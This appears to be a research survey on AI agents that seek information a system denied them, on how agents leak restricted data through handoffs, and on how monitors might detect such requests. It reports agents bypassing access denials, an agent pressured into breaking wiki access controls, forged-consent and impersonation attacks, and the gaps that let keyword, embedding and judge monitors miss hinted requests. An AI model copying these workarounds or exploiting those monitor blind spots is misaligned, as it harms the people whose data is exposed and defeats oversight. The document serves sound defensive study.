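The closest figure in the card to a count of requests comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions. It also sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising that they were automated. It is unclear from the card which runs these percentages cover.

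In those requests, the agent asked its own user for permission to act, so they are weak evidence about how an agent would ask a payroll clerk for salaries. But they show that an agent can ask properly and still not wait for the answer. A monitor that reduces scrutiny after a transparent request could miss what the agent does next.

Other parts of the card cover related behaviour, but not what agents do after a denial. In tests with simulated workplace software, Sol contacted outsiders without authorisation in 12.9% of cases and Astra in 1.7%, before OpenAI added instructions about when to seek the user's approval. The published category doesn't separate messages that asked for information from messages that disclosed it. In a smaller test, always-on agents built on Astra had to adapt when their permissions or instructions changed partway through a task. They passed in all 17 cases with an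 explicit change of permission.

### From switching tools to asking people

None of these studies measures how often an agent asks a person for information a system denied it, or how often such a request is improper. Any claim about either has to be inferred from how agents behave with tools.

It is reasonable to infer that an agent denied information may ask a colleague who has access, since that is another way to finish its task. Lian and colleagues found that agents carry on by default when nobody gives them a reason to stop, and that gpt-4o-mini chose its own route once the goal seemed reachable. OpenAI attributes much of the misbehaviour in its coding sessions to eagerness to finish and the assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. For example, a rule that blocks a budgeting agent from opening a salary file is unlikely to mention emailing payroll. The agent has a working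 email tool that the host lets it use, and the payroll clerk has the figures.

The figures of 46% to 100% from the experiment with advice also don't estimate how often agents would send improper requests, because agents often ask instead of bypassing a denial. A model that readily tells its user "I can't open this, can you help?" would have a low bypass rate and a high rate of requests, many of them proper. It is even uncertain whether agents with higher bypass rates would send more improper requests or fewer.

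People are also slower than tools. A second tool returns its result within the same run, while a clerk may reply tomorrow, refuse, or ask why the agent wants to know. That could make agents less inclined to ask, or more inclined to give a reason that will get a quick answer. Only about half a dozen of Lian and colleagues' 43 scenarios are about whether someone gets to see information. Most of the others forbid a change, such as a payment, or a transfer of data to somebody else, neither of which a colleague can provide by replying to an email.

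An agent's response to a denial also depends on its operator's instructions. *AC4A* has four response modes, and the operator selects one through the agent's system prompt. One mode is "Ask", and another has the agent retry until the system automatically sets the right permissions. A count of requests from a single company's agents would therefore partly reflect which mode the operator had chosen.

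A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could keep the comparison between denials and faults, replace the second tool with a mailbox and a few simulated colleagues, and count the messages that ask for the missing content. Asking a colleague for a copy is usually fine after a fault, but after a denial researchers would need to judge each message by the recipient's authority, the channel, whether the message is open about the denial, and whether it is truthful.

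The same test could show whether a denial should name the person who can lift it. Lian and colleagues recommend that hosts keep recovery advice out of denials, a change that removed most of the bypasses in their tests. Taken literally, that recommendation would rule out giving a name. But the recovery advice in their tests pointed agents to a tool that the policy had failed to cover, while a named person would be entitled to refuse the request. Naming the head of HR in the salary denial would probably turn some workarounds into transparent requests, but it might also lead some agents to write to the head of HR with whatever reason seemed most likely to work.

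## What happens when the agent asks another AI agent?

The payroll department's agent may have less information than a payroll clerk about who is requesting salary data, because a message from one agent to another can consist of just a question.

### How the requester's identity gets lost

Suppose the host has denied the budgeting agent the salary file, and the agent turns to the payroll agent. The exchange could go like this:

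1. The budgeting agent calls the payroll agent as if it were a tool and passes it one piece of text: "Return name, grade and base salary for every employee in engineering."
2. The payroll agent receives that text as its task and starts a loop of its own.
3. It queries the salary database with payroll's credentials. The database confirms that the payroll agent may read salaries, and returns them.
4. The payroll agent writes a reply, which reaches the budgeting agent as an ordinary tool result.
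5. The budgeting agent puts the figures in the budget and sends it to the finance manager.

The manager's identity and the denial are lost at step 1. After step 3, the salaries stay private only if the payroll agent leaves them out of its reply, but it cannot reliably determine whose permissions to apply.

The formal model in Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, makes the gap easy to see. It represents a message between agents as

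(a₁, a₂, msg),

where a₁ is the sender, a₂ is the receiver and msg is the text. There is no separate place for the person a₁ is working for, or for what that person may see. The sender can write those facts into the text, but the receiver can't verify them there. Longer chains make this worse. If the payroll agent asks a benefits agent for help, the benefits agent sees only a request from payroll.

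### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older version of this problem. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code for the machine, had permission to write to its own directory so it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

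According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It used its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it, so the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without permission to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

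The payroll agent is also a deputy, but it has less information than the compiler did. The compiler ran with the user's authority as well as its own, while the payroll agent receives only text. Its mistake is also harder to block. An operating system can check every attempt to write a file, but the payroll agent may have a good reason to read the whole salary record and make a mistake only in what it includes in its reply.

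Ji and colleagues show how easily agents take on this role. In their demonstration, a user installs a search agent from an outside source, not knowing that it contains hidden instructions. The search agent can't control the front door, so it broadcasts a message asking the other agents to unlock it, and the smart lock agent does. Their defence, SEAgent, tracks how information moves between agents and tools and blocks tool calls that follow a forbidden path. It stopped every attack in their benchmarks. However, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an adversary prompts them to. A budgeting agent that asks for salaries just to finish its task does so without an adversary, and the experiments on switching tools suggest that agents do such things unprompted.

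### Careless answers

Ma and colleagues' simulated company provides the fullest measurement of how agents answer each other. An employee with few permissions asks an assistant agent a legitimate planning question, for example about a project's budget. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist can open the complete record and answers in free text.

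The researchers tested ten models from seven developers, running each model three times in each department, for a total of 90 runs. The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on to the employee in 70 of those (78% of all runs). The three runs in which the assistant didn't pass it on all involved the same model in the same department.

Seven of the ten models leaked in eight or nine of their nine runs. GPT-5.6 Terra leaked in six, GPT-5.5 in three and Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the ten, in one. Llama's low count may not be a sign of caution. In one of its HR runs without a leak, the specialist's reply reached the assistant as a broken fragment, and the assistant told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team, though HR had confirmed nothing.

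The specialists did protect some information:

| Department | Restricted information | Runs that disclosed it (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Pay | 0 |
| HR | Performance rating | 21 |
| HR | Performance plan or watch status | 21 |
| Finance | Variance from forecast | 18 |
| Security | Containment plan | 24 |
| Security | Incident status | 27 |

Salaries never leaked, which is mildly encouraging for the salary example. But the HR specialists were not applying the employee's permissions, or they would have withheld the performance ratings too. The models have probably learned that salaries are private and are less careful with other personnel details.

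The specialists had a tool for sending questions to the agent that had delegated the task, and software answered those questions from verified session data. They used it in six of the 90 runs, always after opening the record. They asked eight questions, all about the business, such as which fiscal year applied, and never asked who the employee was or what the employee could see. The software returned the employee's identity and permissions anyway, but no specialist used them to limit its answer. In fairness, the tool's description didn't mention permissions.

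Searching for the restricted text also missed many leaks. A language model acting as judge counted 70 leaks in total. The researchers had planted unique markers in the restricted fields, but an exact search for them found only 32 of the leaks because the agents often paraphrased. Searching for a list of telltale phrases found 64, with no false alarms in the 20 clean runs.

Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a weak setup, so the 78% is not an estimate for real companies. The handoff did not carry the employee's permissions, the specialist's instructions favoured trust and complete answers, and the record tool returned every field. The researchers also made the restricted details relevant to the question.

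More importantly, the experiment measures careless answering rather than the pursuit of denied content, because the employee never sought private data and no system had denied the assistant anything. A blunt request for every engineer's salary might fail where these innocent questions succeeded, since it names the one thing the specialists protected. Or it might succeed more often, because an agent seeking specific information can explain, insist and try again.

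### Carrying permissions through the handoff

Ma and colleagues then repaired the handoff. Each request to a specialist now had to contain four items:

- the person who originally asked
- the person or project that the question is about
- the fields that the original requester may see
- the question itself

The host takes the first two from the session and the list of fields from company policy, so the assistant can't invent them. Before the specialist starts work, the host rejects any request that doesn't fit this format. The specialist is also instructed to return only the listed fields.

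In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee, and the assistant still responded to the task every time. The result is promising, but the test was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 16.1%. The researchers tested the repair only on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the ten models in the main delegation experiment, so there is no leak rate from before the repair to compare with. The usefulness check was also lenient, because a response passed if it contained at least one keyword from the task.

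Before the repair, an employee called Alex asked about a project's budget. Alex was entitled to six fields, including the project's owner and public budget status, but the finance specialist added four more, among them a sealed vendor bid of $2,437,910. In a finance run after the repair, the assistant sent three requests without the required format. The host rejected all three, and writing Alex's identity into the question didn't help. The assistant then used the public directory to report that the allocation was still pending, named the project owner, and advised Alex to confirm the figure before relying on it. That is roughly what an agent should do after a denial. But the specialist never received a valid question in this run, so it never had to filter a reply.

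A specialist that receives the original requester's verified identity may still open the full record, and has to follow its instructions about which fields to leave out. The simulation has a stricter option, in which the record tool returns only the fields that the requester may see, and returns nothing if the request arrives without a verified identity. This is closer to Hardy's capabilities, because the specialist can't disclose fields it hasn't received.

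### An agent that won't accept the denial

When one agent reports a denial to another, the second may tell it to keep trying. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes a test in which this happened. Irregular simulated a corporate network where a lead agent sent an analyst agent to retrieve documents from an internal wiki. The analyst was denied access to a restricted document and reported this. The lead agent refused to accept the denial as a reason for failure and demanded a workaround. As the pressure grew, the analyst broke through the wiki's access controls and delivered the document.

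No person had told either agent to do this or planted malicious instructions. According to Irregular, the lead agent reacted this way because it had been instructed to persist through errors. Such instructions are common in agent prompts because they help agents finish tasks. The company reports that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs" across its tests, but doesn't give a rate for this test.

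The analyst was right to start by reporting the denial to the lead agent, which had assigned the task. But the lead agent had no authority to lift the restriction and had its own instructions to finish. A report of a denial should therefore also reach a person, or at least an agent that can approve or refuse access. The lead agent's reply is also a request for denied content, even though the analyst had no more right to the document than the lead agent did.

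In another of Irregular's tests, a malicious user wanted a social media post that included a password. The agent reviewing the post objected, but gave in after the agent writing it said that management had approved the content and that failure would cost the company money. The writing agent was seeking approval, but a budgeting agent could use the same argument to seek information from the payroll agent.

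### Which requests get private information out of agents

Zhang and Yang (2025) studied such arguments systematically in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. Each simulation has three agents, which represent the person the information is about, a sender who holds it, and a recipient instructed to extract it. In one scenario, a client has told a lawyer about criminal allegations, and the lawyer's pen pal tries to find out what they are.

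The results are scored by *leak velocity*, which is 100% if the sender (the agent being asked) gives everything away in its first action, falls the later the information leaks, and is zero if nothing leaks. In 100 scenarios with straightforward requests and GPT-4.1 mini in every role, the average was 31.2%, even though the sender was told to maintain the highest privacy standards. Most leaks came in the sender's first action, so the recipient often didn't need to argue. Using the full GPT-4.1 as the sender lowered the score to 16.5%, while using it as the recipient raised the score only to 33.0%.

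The researchers then took five scenarios in which simple requests rarely worked. Another model repeatedly rewrote the recipient's instructions, learning from the attempts that extracted the most, and then rewrote the sender's instructions to resist the resulting attacks. After two rounds, the researchers adapted the attacks to the original 100 scenarios. The table gives the average leak velocity at each stage, using the stronger of two adaptations for the impersonation attack in the 100 scenarios.

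| Recipient's approach | Sender's defence | Five scenarios | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General privacy instructions | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| False claim of consent, with urgency | General privacy instructions | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| False claim of consent, with urgency | Explicit consent from the person concerned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonating that person to give consent | Explicit consent from the person concerned | 42.2% | 32.4% |
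| Impersonating that person to give consent | Identity check at every step | 7.1% | 4.9% |

Requiring consent stopped recipients that only claimed to have it, but not those that forged a consent message and then relied on it. The recipient sent the forgery from its own account, which Zhang and Yang think would never work on a person. Checking the sender's identity at each step, and contacting the person concerned if necessary, mostly stopped this attack. Zhang and Yang struggled to find another attack that worked better.

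However, the identity checks were only instructions, and weaker models didn't follow them well. In the five scenarios, the checks reduced GPT-4.1's score against impersonation from 6.8% to zero, but GPT-4.1 nano's only from 17.1% to 16.1%. Letting a model reason for longer rarely helped, because its reasoning tended to start with the claim that it had consent.

These results are from 2025 and mostly from small models, but GPT-5.1, a newer model, made the same mistake in a test with a live Outlook account. It accepted the forged consent and disclosed a mental health diagnosis in three of five attempts, and flagged the message as suspicious in the other two.

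The simulations have two limits. The person concerned never gave consent, so a sender that refused every request would have scored perfectly. The recipients were instructed to extract information, so the study shows what works when an agent tries, but not what a budgeting agent would write unprompted after a denial. It is still fairly clear that if a message claims the head of HR has approved the release, or even appears to come from the head of HR, the payroll agent should confirm it through a channel the requester doesn't control.

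### When a person does the asking

Agents also disclose information to people who have no right to it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and files. Each agent had an owner, and one of the things the researchers tested was what it would do for other people.

One researcher complained to an agent about a lost email, said time was running out, and asked for a list of all recent messages. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When asked for the contents, it provided the text of nine unrelated emails.

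Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent forwarded it without redacting the number, bank account or medical details. The HR specialists similarly withheld pay but disclosed performance ratings. In both cases, the agents seem to have reacted to a familiar label for private information rather than to who was asking. A budgeting agent could get past the same kind of caution by asking for "the engineering cost workbook".

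Suspicion also did not carry over between conversations. A researcher who had made several dubious requests changed their display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, the agent compared user IDs and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange, accepted the name, and followed orders to delete its own memory files.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures rather than measure how often they happen. They gave outsiders direct access to the agents, against the security advice for the software they used. Some attempts failed, including one to obtain an agent's configuration files. Still, the display name trick shows why a payroll agent shouldn't have to judge a requester only from what appears in the current conversation.

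### What to log at each handoff

A monitor can't reconstruct who wanted what if each agent's log begins with the message it received. It needs a record that follows the request from agent to agent. The format that Ma and colleagues used for their repair supplies most of this record, but a monitor also needs the question in two versions. For the payroll request, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
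|---|---|
| Original requester | Finance manager, through the budgeting agent |
| Scope | Headcount and department totals, not individual salaries |
| Question as asked | "Draft next year's budget for the engineering department." |
| Question as passed on | "Return name, grade and base salary for every employee in engineering." |

The difference between the last two entries is the most useful evidence here, because the manager didn't request names and a budget doesn't obviously need them. The answering agent can also retrieve more than it needs to. In a session from another benchmark that Ma and colleagues examined, an agent needed an access token for one service. The agent with access to the credentials looked up the passwords for every account, and those for nine services ended up in the record. The log should therefore also show what the answering agent looked up and what it returned.

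The scope needs some care. In the simulated company, the employee was the one who lacked permission, so passing on the employee's permissions was enough. In the salary example, the manager may read the file and the budgeting agent may not. If the handoff carried only the manager's permissions, the payroll agent would conclude that it could release the salaries. The scope should instead be what everyone who will receive the answer may see:

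scope = P(u) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ),

where P(u) is the set of information that the original requester may see, and P(a₁) to P(aₙ) are the sets for the agents that the answer passes through on its way back. The budgeting agent's set doesn't include individual salaries, so neither does the scope.

The host should write these entries, since an agent could leave out the denial or misstate the requester. SEAgent, from Ji and colleagues, connects entries in a graph with a node for each user, agent, tool call and database, and a link for each exchange. The graph stores the arguments of tool calls, but a link between two agents records only that one contacted the other, not what it asked. The graph also resets after each round of work, although a memory component can bring back earlier entries that seem relevant. A monitor would need the text of the messages and a longer-lasting record to connect Monday's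 denial with Tuesday's question to the payroll agent.

If a log like this stores the payroll agent's full reply, anyone who can read the log can read the salaries. Recording the names of the disclosed fields instead of their values avoids most of that risk, but this requires identifying which fields a paraphrased reply discloses.

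## How does a monitor recognise a request for denied content in a message?

An agent can paraphrase a request for information as easily as the information itself. A payroll clerk who reads "what is everyone in engineering on these days?" understands that the question is about salaries, although the message contains neither the word "salaries" nor the name of the denied file. A monitor has to reach the same conclusion from the text, preferably before the host delivers the message.

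The job has five steps:

1. Collect every message the agent sends, on any channel.
2. Decide whether the message asks for something.
3. Work out what it asks for.
4. Compare that with the denied content.
5. Look up whether the addressee may release it.

The easiest monitor to build gives all of these steps to a language model in one prompt, but separating them helps because they fail for different reasons and some don't need a language model. The comparison needs a description of the denied content, which the host must store when it issues the denial. For the budgeting agent, the description might be "the current base salary of each engineer, by name".

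### Collecting messages from four channels

A monitor can't judge a message it never receives, and many existing checks cover only some channels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticises current privacy defences for agents on this point. Across 4,979 runs with five models, *AgentLeak* (2026) found a leak rate of 27.2% in final outputs and 68.8% in messages between agents, so an auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed much of the leakage. These figures are for disclosures, not requests, but a request to the payroll agent travels through the same channel as the messages between agents.

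The four channels from the salary example differ in what the host can read and stop:

| Channel | What the monitor can read | Can the host hold it before delivery? | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the user | The full text | Yes, if the host checks closing messages as well as tool calls | Where the user gets the answer |
| Email or chat message to a colleague | Text, recipients and attachments | Yes | A spoken reply, or a forwarded copy |
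| Web form | Field labels and entries, or separate clicks and keystrokes | Usually, at the final click | Who reads the entry, and what an outside site does with it |
| Call to another agent | The text of the call | Yes | The other agent's own calls, if a different host runs it |

Chat applications often display a reply while the model is still producing it. To stop a question from reaching the user, the host has to hold back the text until the monitor has read it, so the user waits a little longer for every reply.

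Forms are the most awkward channel to monitor. If the agent has a special tool for the HR form, the whole entry arrives in one call, but many agents fill in forms through a browser. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of groups of agents, includes browser tests in which the agents click, type, scroll and navigate. Such an agent might type "engineering, by name" in one call and "annual pay review" in the next, then click "submit". The first entry means little without the field's label, "data needed", so the monitor has to assemble the form and judge it at the final click. Even that can be too late on an outside site, because some pages send text to their server as the visitor types.

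Replies can bypass the host. The payroll clerk could phone the finance manager and read out the salaries, and the manager could type them into the chat. The record would then show the salaries coming from the user, and the agent's original email would be the only sign that they came from the clerk.

### Spotting the request

People ask for information using both questions and directives. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), a paper on text generation, distinguishes them by purpose. A question, such as "What time does the meeting start?", seeks information that the listener seems to have. A directive seeks an action, so "Can you send me the file?" counts as one despite its question mark. If a system has denied an agent salary data, a monitor needs to catch both "What does each engineer earn?" and "Send me the salary file".

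Many requests have neither form. Linguists grade requests by how directly they state what the speaker wants. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) provides the levels and window examples below. The right-hand column applies the levels to the budgeting agent.

| Level | Example | Salary version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Open the window." | "Send me the engineers' salaries." |
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | "Could you send me the engineers' salaries?" |
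| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | "It would help to know what each engineer earns." |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | "The pay lines in my engineering budget are still blank." |

*CEI* (2026), a test of how well models read implied meaning, summarises two explanations of why people hint. One is politeness, which makes people less direct when they ask for more or when the listener has more power. The other is deniability, since someone who only remarked that the pay lines were blank can later deny asking for anything. An agent can hint without either motive. It learned to write from people, so its polite email to payroll may hint at a request instead of stating it.

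Simple rules that look for question marks and phrases like "could you" and "please send" catch the first two levels fairly well but mostly miss hints. Language models do better, but in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), most were significantly less accurate on indirect utterances than on direct ones, usually because they confused the literal meaning with the implied one. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which did slightly better on indirect utterances, as people did. That model is old now, so current large models can probably recognise hints. But the study found especially uneven results among small models, which operators have reason to use for a check that runs on every message because they cost less to run.

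Mild hints are hard even for people to recognise as requests. "The pay lines in my engineering budget are still blank" is a status report if the agent sends it to its user, but probably a request if it sends it to a payroll clerk. The monitor therefore needs both the text and the addressee to determine whether a message is a request.

### Working out what the message asks for

Once the monitor has found a request, it has to identify what the sender is asking for, which the message sometimes doesn't name. *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (2024) includes a customer who wants to rent a film without subtitles but doesn't mention them, saying instead, "I prefer watching films in their native language without any language barriers."

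Other messages refer to information they don't name. "Could you send me the same for engineering?" could refer to salaries, headcount or holiday dates, depending on the previous email. A message-level monitor can't determine which is meant unless the host also gives it the email thread.

It helps if the monitor writes down the object in a fixed form before comparing it. For the message to the clerk, it could write "information: base salary; people: all engineers; detail: individual; period: current". The fixed form makes the comparison easier to check and distinguishes a request for individual salaries from one for a department total, even though both concern the same subject and people.

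### Comparing the request with the denied content

Keyword and pattern rules are the simplest way to do the comparison. The host could flag any message that contains "salary", "salaries" or the file's name. These rules are fast, and anyone can see why they flagged a message. They work well for exact strings such as file names and record numbers, which rarely appear in a message by accident. But they miss synonyms their author didn't think of, such as "compensation" or "earnings".

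Experience with shell commands suggests that pattern matching leaves large gaps. In public policy files for Google's Gemini CLI, Lian and colleagues found that 437 of 468 rules for blocking shell commands matched a prefix or pattern. One policy author wrote 145 test cases for getting round an earlier deny list, and 94 of them got through. A list of forbidden words would probably do worse on emails, which lack the strict syntax of commands.

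Embeddings deal with synonyms better. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is *cosine similarity*:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. If each text had only two numbers, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 24/25, or 0.96. Lists with the same direction have a similarity of 1, and lists with unrelated directions have a similarity of about 0.

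As with a suspicion score, the operator has to pick a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a message that scores 0.79 against the description of the denied content raises an alert, and one that scores 0.66 doesn't.

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and much less what the writer is doing with it. A monitor that relies on them may flag "I couldn't open the engineering salary file, so I used last year's total" because it is very close in subject to the denied content. But the sentence asks for nothing, and it is the kind of honest report that an operator wants from an agent. The monitor can also miss a request in a long email, because one sentence about pay in a page about project deadlines barely affects the embedding of the whole page. It should therefore compare sentence by sentence.

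A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that learns to sort texts from labelled examples. It can learn to distinguish asking for salaries from mentioning them. However, the host may deny a file only seconds before the agent writes to the clerk, which leaves no time to collect examples of requests for that particular file. A classifier is therefore better suited to a general question, such as whether a message asks for personal information. To handle a new denial, it would have to take both the message and a description of the denied content as input, and learn from many such pairs.

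A language model used as a judge can check for newly denied content as soon as the host adds a description of that content to its prompt. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) has a good example of such a prompt, although it is for detecting disclosures rather than requests. The judge, GPT-5-nano, receives the operator's rule, the agent's task and the history so far, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the agent is breaking the rule. One question in the prompt is whether the agent has shared the protected value "or any part of it". A judge of requests needs the same clause, because otherwise an agent could avoid detection by asking for one engineer at a time.

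In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a language model judge looked for leaks of protected information in records of agents' work. It agreed with human annotators on 46 of 50 tasks (92%) and on 95.5% of 157 individual items. The paper attributes this largely to the clear written statements of what was protected, and to the judge pointing to the leaked text. Pointing to the relevant text is harder with requests, because a request only describes what the agent wants, whereas a leaked salary appears on the page. But clear statements of what is protected also help a judge recognise requests, which is a strong argument for storing a precise description of the information with each denial.

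In an experiment by Lian and colleagues, a guard model checked an agent's actions after a failed tool call. The guard had to infer whether the call had been denied or had hit a fault, using only the text the agent saw. It stopped most attempts to get around a denial, but also blocked most legitimate attempts to recover from a fault. The host can distinguish denials from faults, so it should label denials for the monitor.

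Judges also read whatever the agent wrote, including any attempt to persuade. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies language models that vet the tool calls of hacking agents, compares judges that see different amounts of the session. A judge that sees only the policy and the proposed call needs little compute, and outsiders have almost no way to influence it by planting instructions in tool results. But the agent writes the proposed call, so the judge still reads any persuasion in it, such as the claim "HR has already cleared this" in an email to payroll.

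### Six messages about salaries

Suppose the host has denied the budgeting agent the salary file, and the agent then writes one of the following messages to the payroll clerk. The keyword rule looks for "salary" or "salaries". The similarity column shows how similar each message is to the description of the denied content, with an alert at 0.70. The judge scores each message from 0 to 10, with an alert at 6. The scores are invented.

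| Type | Message | Keyword? | Similarity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | "Could you send me each engineer's current salary by noon?" | Yes | 0.88 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | "How much does each person on the engineering team earn?" | No | 0.79 | 9 |
| Hint | "It would help to know what everyone in engineering is on." | No | 0.55 | 7 |
| Part of the content | "What do the two lead engineers earn?" | No | 0.66 | 8 |
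| Summary | "What is the average salary in each engineering grade?" | Yes | 0.81 | 5 |
| Innocent question | "When does the engineering salary review close?" | Yes | 0.74 | 1 |

A keyword rule catches plainly worded requests but misses paraphrases, hints and requests for part of the content. It also raises alerts for innocent questions.

Measuring similarity catches the paraphrase, but no threshold classifies all six messages correctly. At 0.70, the monitor misses the hint and the question about the lead engineers, and it flags the innocent question. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 catches every real request but still flags the innocent question. Raising it to 0.75 removes that false alarm, but the monitor still misses two requests. The innocent question scores higher than the hint because it shares vocabulary with the denied content, while the hint shares only its meaning.

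Checking whether the message contains a request doesn't rule out the innocent question either, because it is a request for a date. The monitor can clear it only by identifying the information requested, as the judge in this example does when it gives the question a 1.

The summary is difficult for a different reason. The policy denies the agent individual salaries, and an average isn't an individual salary, so a score of 5 seems fair. But if the department has only one principal engineer, the average for that grade is that person's pay, and the agent may well know this because it can read the headcount plan. No method can determine from the message alone whether the summary is denied content, so the company has to decide which summaries count, for example by treating any average over fewer than five people as individual data. The host can then put that rule in the description and look up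 the size of each grade.

The monitor has to make a similar but easier decision when a message asks for only part of the content. If an agent was denied a list of forty named employees' salaries, a request for two of them is still a request for named employees' salaries. Parts of other content may be harmless. For example, a denied contract probably has a title and a date that nobody minds sharing.

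### Checking the addressee

Any of these messages could be proper if the agent sent it to the head of HR, who is allowed to release the salaries. The monitor therefore needs a list of who can release what. The host should look up the addressee in that list with a database query, rather than have a language model guess what a "payroll lead" is allowed to do.

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, give a reason for caution about such guesses. They showed five models 300 conversations about renting a home, one message at a time, and asked whether to continue, verify, warn or stop. In 60 of the conversations, the person offering the home might be real but had no control over the property. GPT-4o intervened in 15 of these and never identified the problem at its first intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 51 but identified it correctly in only 16. The models were judging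 the person making a request, while a monitor judges the person receiving one, but a monitor could easily make a similar mistake. For example, it might assume that a payroll clerk can release salary data because the clerk has access to it, when the clerk has no right to do so.

The lookup is harder when a message doesn't have a single, known reader. If the agent emails the head of HR and copies the payroll clerk, the clerk may answer first. A shared inbox or chat channel has many readers, and a form may not name any. It seems safest to require that every recipient have authority to release the content, and to treat unknown readers as having none. This will cause some false alarms about legitimate forms, which the operator can reduce by registering the forms that go to the right office.

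### Evidence from social engineering research

Most research on finding requests for sensitive information concerns *social engineering*, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage et al., 2024) presents SEConvo, an early dataset of such conversations written by a language model. It contains 1,400 LinkedIn-style conversations in which someone poses as an academic collaborator, funder, journalist or recruiter. The person has malicious intent in about half of them, and any requests for sensitive information in the rest are reasonable.

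The ConvoSentinel detector first uses a model to check each message for a request for sensitive information. If the model finds one, the system uses embeddings to retrieve the three most similar excerpts from earlier labelled conversations, and a second model uses them as examples to judge the intent behind the request. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation together with the earlier findings and gives a verdict.

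The paper reports results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged messages that really are requests, with recall R, the share of real requests that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 scores about 0.85. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, messages with a request and messages without one.

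For single messages, the researchers measured how well the model detected a request and how well it named the type of information sought, such as a date of birth. They scored the naming by cosine similarity between the model's answer and the annotator's.

| Model | Detecting a request (macro F1) | Naming the information (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large, trained for the task | 0.89 | 0.82 |
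| Flan-T5 Base, trained for the task | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, without examples | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Llama2-7B, without examples | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The small trained models were better than the general language models at detecting that a message asked for something sensitive, but worse at identifying what it asked for. This is decent evidence for using a different method for each step, although the models are old and the training set had only 40 conversations.

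The gain was smaller for whole conversations. ConvoSentinel with GPT-4-Turbo reached a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4-Turbo given two worked examples. Its prompts contained 61.5% less text, so the main benefit was lower cost. It reached a macro F1 of 0.74 after only five messages.

Some of the researchers behind ConvoSentinel later generated 1,350 more conversations, with targets who had different personalities. On these, ConvoSentinel's F1 score fell to 0.64 with one language model inside it and 0.52 with another (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*). Their replacement, SE-OmniGuard, scored 0.815. It uses several small models to assess one aspect each, such as the attacker's strategy, and a larger model to combine their findings. But it also received the target's personality and a fixed list of strategies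 in advance, which a real monitor wouldn't have.

Kumarage and colleagues attribute the weak results to detectors that rely too much on explicit requests for sensitive information. Attackers who failed tended to ask openly and repeatedly, so they were easier to catch than those who patiently built trust. Relying on explicit requests is less of a flaw in a monitor for denied content, because it needs to find the request itself. An agent that chats with the payroll clerk and never asks for the salaries has done nothing wrong. However, the monitor could still miss an agent that asks by hinting.

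Several newer studies support the case for training. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean model with 10.8 billion parameters, trained on the task, scored 0.98 at detecting scams and beat GPT-4o by 13%. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 11,573 conversations drawn from real scam reports to test how well models predict when a scammer is about to ask for money or data. The models were compared on AUC, which measures how well a model's scores rank risky moments above safe ones. BERT, a small model trained on the task, scored 83.4, while four language models without that training scored between 63 and 70. A formula based only on the number of turns so far also beat those four, with a score of 77.6.

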